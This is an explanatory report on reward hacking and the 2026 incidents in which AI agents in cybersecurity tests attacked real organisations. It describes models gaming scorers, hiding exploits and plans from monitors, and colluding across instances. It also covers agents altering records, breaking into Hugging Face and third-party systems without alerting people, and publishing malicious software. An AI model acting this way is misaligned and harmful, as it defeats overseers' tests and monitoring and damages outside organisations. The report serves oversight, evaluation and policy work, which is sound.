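Two of the five harmful cases depend heavily on what counts as the true reward. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues counted as worse because their true reward was the patient's costs. The larger COVID agents kept both infections and restrictions low on average by acting early, but this caused political harm that the proxy left out. A doctor might well prefer these larger agents. The traffic results are therefore better examples of a system that became more capable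 but less useful.

All these agents learned a single task from scratch. They are useful for showing how size can matter, but not for estimating how often a modern language model will cheat.

### Telling a model not to cheat

To find out whether repairs remove the behavior, we need tests of the models themselves. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, designed its programming and AI research tasks to resist cheating, but its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that leading models still exploited them. One task asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. Instead, o3's code found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the mechanism needed to time the program properly.

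METR counted reward hacking in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on one set of tasks, but in 39 of 128 runs (30.4 percent) on a set of harder research tasks. On one research task, o3 reward hacked in all 21 runs. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to exploit and perhaps prompted the model to try. The difficulty of the tasks may also have contributed.

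The cheapest repair is to tell the model not to cheat. METR tried four instructions on the task called Optimize LLM Foundry, running the model 20 times with each and counting how often it began by describing a plan to reward hack. MIRI reproduces the results:

| Addition to the task | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
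| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the instructions came close to stopping the behavior on this task. With 20 runs, a difference of 10 percentage points is only two runs, which is too few to conclude that one instruction was better than another.

This result is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. METR notes that the boat had no general knowledge of what people wanted from a race. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, o3 answered no all 10 times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes.

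A scoring function that lets a program read the answer has a bug, and METR recommends fixing it. But METR also points out that o3 earned no reward during these tests, so it had presumably learned during training to look for shortcuts. Fixing the test removes an opportunity to cheat but doesn't change what the model learned.

METR warns that punishing a model in training whenever a monitor detects cheating may, like the penalties CNAS discussed, only teach the model to hide the behavior. It therefore prefers to use the monitor to find exploits and then patch the scoring function, an approach it calls more robust but more difficult.

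### A model whose ability METR could not measure

A year later, cheating interfered with measurement when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software setup, but it gives no percentage. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

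METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR obtained three very different estimates:

- about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, its normal practice;
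- more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success;
- 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. A defense agency would have the same problem in an acceptance test, because the score would depend on how well the agency detected cheating and how it handled the cases it found.

METR cautions that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect the cheating rate, and it can count only the cheating it detects, so its finding does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than every other model in ordinary use. OpenAI had to approve the published summary, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

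METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A successful repair should also lower the rate, so officials need evidence of how thoroughly the testers looked as well as how often they found problems.

### Reward hacking that spread to other misconduct

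According to MIRI's summary of a study Anthropic reported in November 2025, models that learned to reward hack in training also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Anthropic had more success with telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still exploits the loophole, but it is now following instructions, which seems to keep it from learning a general habit of misconduct. MIRI adds that the reasons this works are poorly understood and that Anthropic recommends it as one safeguard among several.

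Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the central result. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They trained the model five times under each condition. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end.

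Jose and Stastny then tested for misconduct unrelated to the programming problems. In one scenario, the model could try to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules in order to expand its own role. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across the combined tests, but models trained with the inoculating instruction behaved about as well as those that had never learned to cheat.

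They also trained models in a version of the environment with the loopholes patched. These models did not learn to reward hack and showed less of the wider misconduct. So patching before training can prevent the tendency from forming, but patching METR's tests afterwards could not undo what o3 had already learned.

But a third remedy made the model behave worse. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. When questioned, the model approved of reward hacking, even under pressure to change its answer, so the training seemed to have worked. After it learned to cheat, however, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

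Other evidence on inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a clear benefit in two small Qwen models, which cheated in nearly 100 percent of cases while the instruction was present and hardly ever once the researchers removed it. The result leaves open what a model would do if a user's request resembled the instruction.

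### Patching the environment

Engineers have had good results with patches too. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on realistic tasks that offered both an honest solution and a shortcut. In one task, a model had to find certain records in a large log file. The honest method took about eight steps, but o3 noticed a file meant only for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

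Thaman reports that such simple changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing the rate of successful work. This is some of the best evidence for treating specification gaming as an engineering problem, because the models were able to do the work and usually did it once the shortcut was removed.

Repairs become harder when there are many loopholes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 benchmark tasks in which researchers told three leading models to cheat but did not show them the grader's code. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22 percent. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. These figures measure how many tasks had weaknesses, and models that are not told to cheat might exploit far fewer.

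The same audit often found several different exploits in one task, so blocking one could leave others open. The auditors therefore recommend searching again after every repair. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates this work with three AI agents. One looks for an exploit, the second patches the grader, and the third checks that an honest solution still passes, since a grader could block every exploit by rejecting all solutions. The loop reduced the success of attacks that the researchers had kept out of the repair process, which is better evidence that the repairs work than blocking the attacks used to make them.

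A patch can also lead a system to look for workarounds. According to MIRI, when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain ways of using the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. Charles Ofria's digital organisms behaved similarly, although they had no instructions to evade a test and no awareness that one existed.

### Lower rates in later models

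CNAS reported in *Off Target* that some later models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved less than their predecessors. Thaman's finding of a 0 percent exploit rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with this, since METR had seen reward hacking in the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests differed, so they can't show the size of the improvement.

A model with a measured exploit rate of zero may still cheat sometimes. Thaman ran each model on 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, and finding no exploits in those 75 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent. More importantly, models with rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses reward hacking only while an honest solution is within reach.

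A later Anthropic model also did much worse on another test. MIRI cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Sonnet 4.5's lower rate is a real achievement on the tasks Thaman used, but a buyer can't assume it will hold for harder work or for the next model.

### Automated researchers who repaired ten failures

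The most optimistic recent evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For reward hacking, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on several benchmarks, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

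The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

If training raises the model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once without making the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

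For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are much stronger evidence than the usual anecdote about a patch, because Chen and colleagues tested whether the repair worked beyond the measure used to develop it. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

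However, a "mitigated" failure is not necessarily eliminated. In one run on flattery, for example, the full system closed about 29 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a kind of training that can teach reward hacking. They also limit their claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic, whose model did the research, but the team has published its code and benchmarks, so others can check the results.

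The automated researchers sometimes gamed their own scores. A monitor identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these methods, and none of the ten reported successes depended on one. They warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

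### What repairs have removed so far

Repairs have removed many specific exploits, and most of the cheating in the test environment disappeared after Thaman changed it. Developers can also prevent some of the learning that leads to cheating by patching the training environment before they train a new system, as Jose and Stastny did with Llama. New training methods have reduced the measured tendency of small open models to reward hack, including on a benchmark that was not used to develop the methods.

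Nobody has yet shown that a repair removes reward hacking from any of the most capable commercial models across tasks the model has not seen. Some of these models rarely cheat on ordinary tasks, but they cheat more often on harder ones, and METR's 2026 test found frequent cheating in a model released after years of work on the problem. An official can reasonably ask a contractor to fix every known loophole, but should still pay someone else to look for others.

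## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were explained

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models had broken into other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack practice targets in sealed environments, but they reached the internet and attacked real ones. As with the boat, people could attribute these events to a proxy objective or to a programming bug.

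It helps to ask what allowed an agent to reach an outside organization separately from why it attacked once it could, because access alone does not explain the attack.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models with ExploitGym, in which an agent has to build a working attack on a program with a known weakness. The agent proves the attack worked by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. From July 11 to 13, agents in this test broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose time horizon METR could not measure reliably.

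Fortune (2026) wrote on July 29 that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI also said that the agents were looking for solutions online, but it called this cheating and classed it as reward hacking. OpenAI described reward hacking as a long-standing problem and cited its own work "from a decade ago". The report links to the 2016 post about the boat but doesn't mention the boat.

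OpenAI's best evidence for the proxy explanation comes from the models' training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, and could only check whether its version gave the same outputs. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it. This earned the reward, so training reinforced the behavior. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website didn't let it set one. It took control of parts of the system it had no permission to use, changed the time and also earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that both cheating and this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

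The copied software is a clear case of specification gaming, because OpenAI describes the task, the reward and the shortcut. But OpenAI adds that it often wants a capable agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide during training which ones to discourage.

The bug explanation has support too, because many ExploitGym tasks were probably broken. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators think that some of the programs cannot be attacked through the weakness the agent has to use. The 198 tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

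(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This figure is valuable because it can be calculated without interpreting an agent's reasoning, but it doesn't separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of time. Agents tend to work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason joined the discussion more often.

Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented much of the activity, but it probably wouldn't have changed what the models had already learned to do when they were stuck. They seem to have learned it partly from other bugs. OpenAI says it can't ensure that every training task works as intended at such scale, and the task involving a website with no way to set the time was one of the broken ones. The bug gave the agent a reason to look for another way to complete the task, and the reward then reinforced that behavior.

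OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post from the same day, describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The technical report makes clear that the agents were trying to pass the test, though that phrase alone could suggest they had abandoned it for purposes of their own.

### Agents that already had the flags

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, to examine the agents' behavior. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,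 and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. (Words like "believed" and "hoped" refer here to what the agents wrote in their reasoning.)

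In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received a perfect score.

This complicates both explanations. The real scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, and exploiting that ordinary loophole would have been textbook specification gaming. Instead, the agents spent days trying to get around a stricter scorer that did not exist, and many of their runs ended before they could submit anything. The attack is therefore best described as part of an attempt at specification gaming. A stricter scorer might not have solved the problem, because the agents expected one and responded with more elaborate cheating.

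Rogoff's explanation, that the agents were pursuing the objective they had been given, is only partly right. The agents were told to use one particular weakness and warned that other methods would fail. They pursued a passing score but disregarded the instructions about how to earn it.

OpenAI's account and METR's differ less than they first appear to, because in both the agents wanted to pass without doing the task as intended. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so most wanted both. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail and think the two motives were often hard to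 tell apart.

Other behavior is harder to explain as score-seeking. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others. OpenAI suspects that the models learned to cooperate in training, where it was useful, and kept doing so in a test where it wasn't allowed. If so, this part of the incident resembles the agent that learned to go right instead of getting the coin, and correcting how the test is scored would not fix it.

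The agents also often wrote in their transcripts that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts the idea that they saw nothing wrong. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

The evidence has serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates Wijk and colleagues could examine, could redact anything not already public, and allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. Agents had altered some of the records in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though the only alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the method. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attacking agents ran on, and they say they can't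 rule out that it misled them.

They also could not check OpenAI's claim about training, which was outside the agreed scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a fuller inquiry should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the planned remedies would address the causes.

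OpenAI's remedies cover both explanations. It is isolating its test environments more strictly, monitoring models' written reasoning and responding faster to alarms, and it plans to discourage reward hacking during training. In preliminary experiments, it found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This is encouraging, since telling o3 not to cheat had barely helped in METR's 2025 test. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and it changed the software along with the instructions, so we can't tell which of the two made the difference.

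### Claude models that took real companies for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. All six involved Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models had internet access, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without it.

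The models had to find a flag hidden on another machine, and the instructions set no limits on where to look. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its test.

This is a fair description of how the attacks began. A human contestant who had been told to attack a simulated company might well have made the same mistake. But the three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

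- Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. It had first written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
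- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The misconfiguration cannot explain why one model stopped and another carried on. The newest model behaved best, but the three models faced different tasks, and Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Mythos 5's reasoning also shows how hard it is to establish a motive from a transcript. The model may have really believed the target was simulated, or it may have produced a justification for continuing. Researchers could investigate this by rerunning the test with clearer evidence that the target was real.

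These incidents do not look like specification gaming. The objective was to capture flags, which were supposed to be inside the exercise, and Anthropic doesn't report that any of the attacks on real companies produced one. The models attacked the wrong target rather than exploiting a loophole in the score. Still, the instructions were incomplete. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated clearly which systems were in scope, which would be an easy fix. Anthropic also plans closer monitoring and more training. It wants the training because the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish the software "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

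Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the rest to protect the organizations involved. It was discussing an outside review with METR. Until that review is complete, the account of what the models believed comes from Anthropic itself.

### Meta's disclosure

Meta's account is much shorter. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given a model internet access, and that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta did not explain why the model did this. Irregular told NPR (2026) that it was the same kind of incident as Anthropic's, but Meta would not give NPR more details of what the model did.

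Even if Irregular is right, its comparison doesn't establish the motive, because Anthropic's models responded to the same kind of mistake in three different ways.

| Company | What allowed the attack | Why the agents attacked | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weaknesses in the test environment | To pass the test, mainly by learning about the scorer | Yes in training; an attempt in the attack |
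| Anthropic | Internet access left on by mistake | To find a flag, mostly in the belief that the target was simulated | Probably not |
| Meta | Internet access left on by mistake | Meta has not said | Unknown |

### Explanations for security managers and officials

Reports for security readers often focused on OpenAI's failure to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stressed gaps in monitoring and governance. They had good reason to, because on June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the staff on duty had advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A better response might have prevented the break-in, but the failure to stop the agents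 doesn't explain why they were looking for a way out. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company saw the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. AI software writes the summaries, which do not represent the OECD's official views. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) instead refers to "a misconfigured AI model". According to Meta, Irregular had misconfigured the test, not the model. Someone who relied on the Meta entry would look for the fault in the wrong place, much like a reader of the AI Incident Database's entry on the boat.

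The European think tank cep initially adopted the proxy explanation. Küsters called the event "A Reward-Hacking Incident That Puts Alignment Theory into Practice" in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*. After OpenAI presented more details in August, he argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that reward hacking was "not the whole story", because many agents had shared their methods of attack. He also doubted that monitoring models' written reasoning protects much in practice, since recognizing a problem in one transcript is easier than raising an alarm across millions. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after learning what to look for.

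Küsters also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market, so its rules on reporting incidents probably didn't cover this one. Closing this legal gap would be useful whichever explanation is right.

In an August 7 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, U.S. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected misconfiguration as an excuse, calling such errors "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". She compared Meta's case with the recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but did not mention the boat or any other laboratory example. She described all the incidents as "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" and wrote of the models' successful efforts to get onto the internet. Her account of those efforts fits OpenAI's agents much better than Anthropic's or Meta's, which had internet access because of someone's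 mistake. The word "malicious" also attributes the fault to the machine's character, which does not help in deciding what to repair.

Blunt Rochester's questions to Meta are far better than this description. She asked whether the test's design had created incentives for the attack, whether the task was solvable, and whether anyone had told the model not to break the rules. She also asked what the model's objectives appeared to be and how Meta had established them, for example by repeating the test with controlled variations. The answers could show whether Meta's incident was closer to OpenAI's or to Anthropic's.

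For the longer term, she called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents. In all three companies' incidents, the agents had a way out of the test, which containment would address. Disclosure would reveal why an agent attacked only if companies had to include the instructions, the scoring and the transcripts. She asked Meta for the instructions and the transcripts by September 7, but not for how the test was scored.
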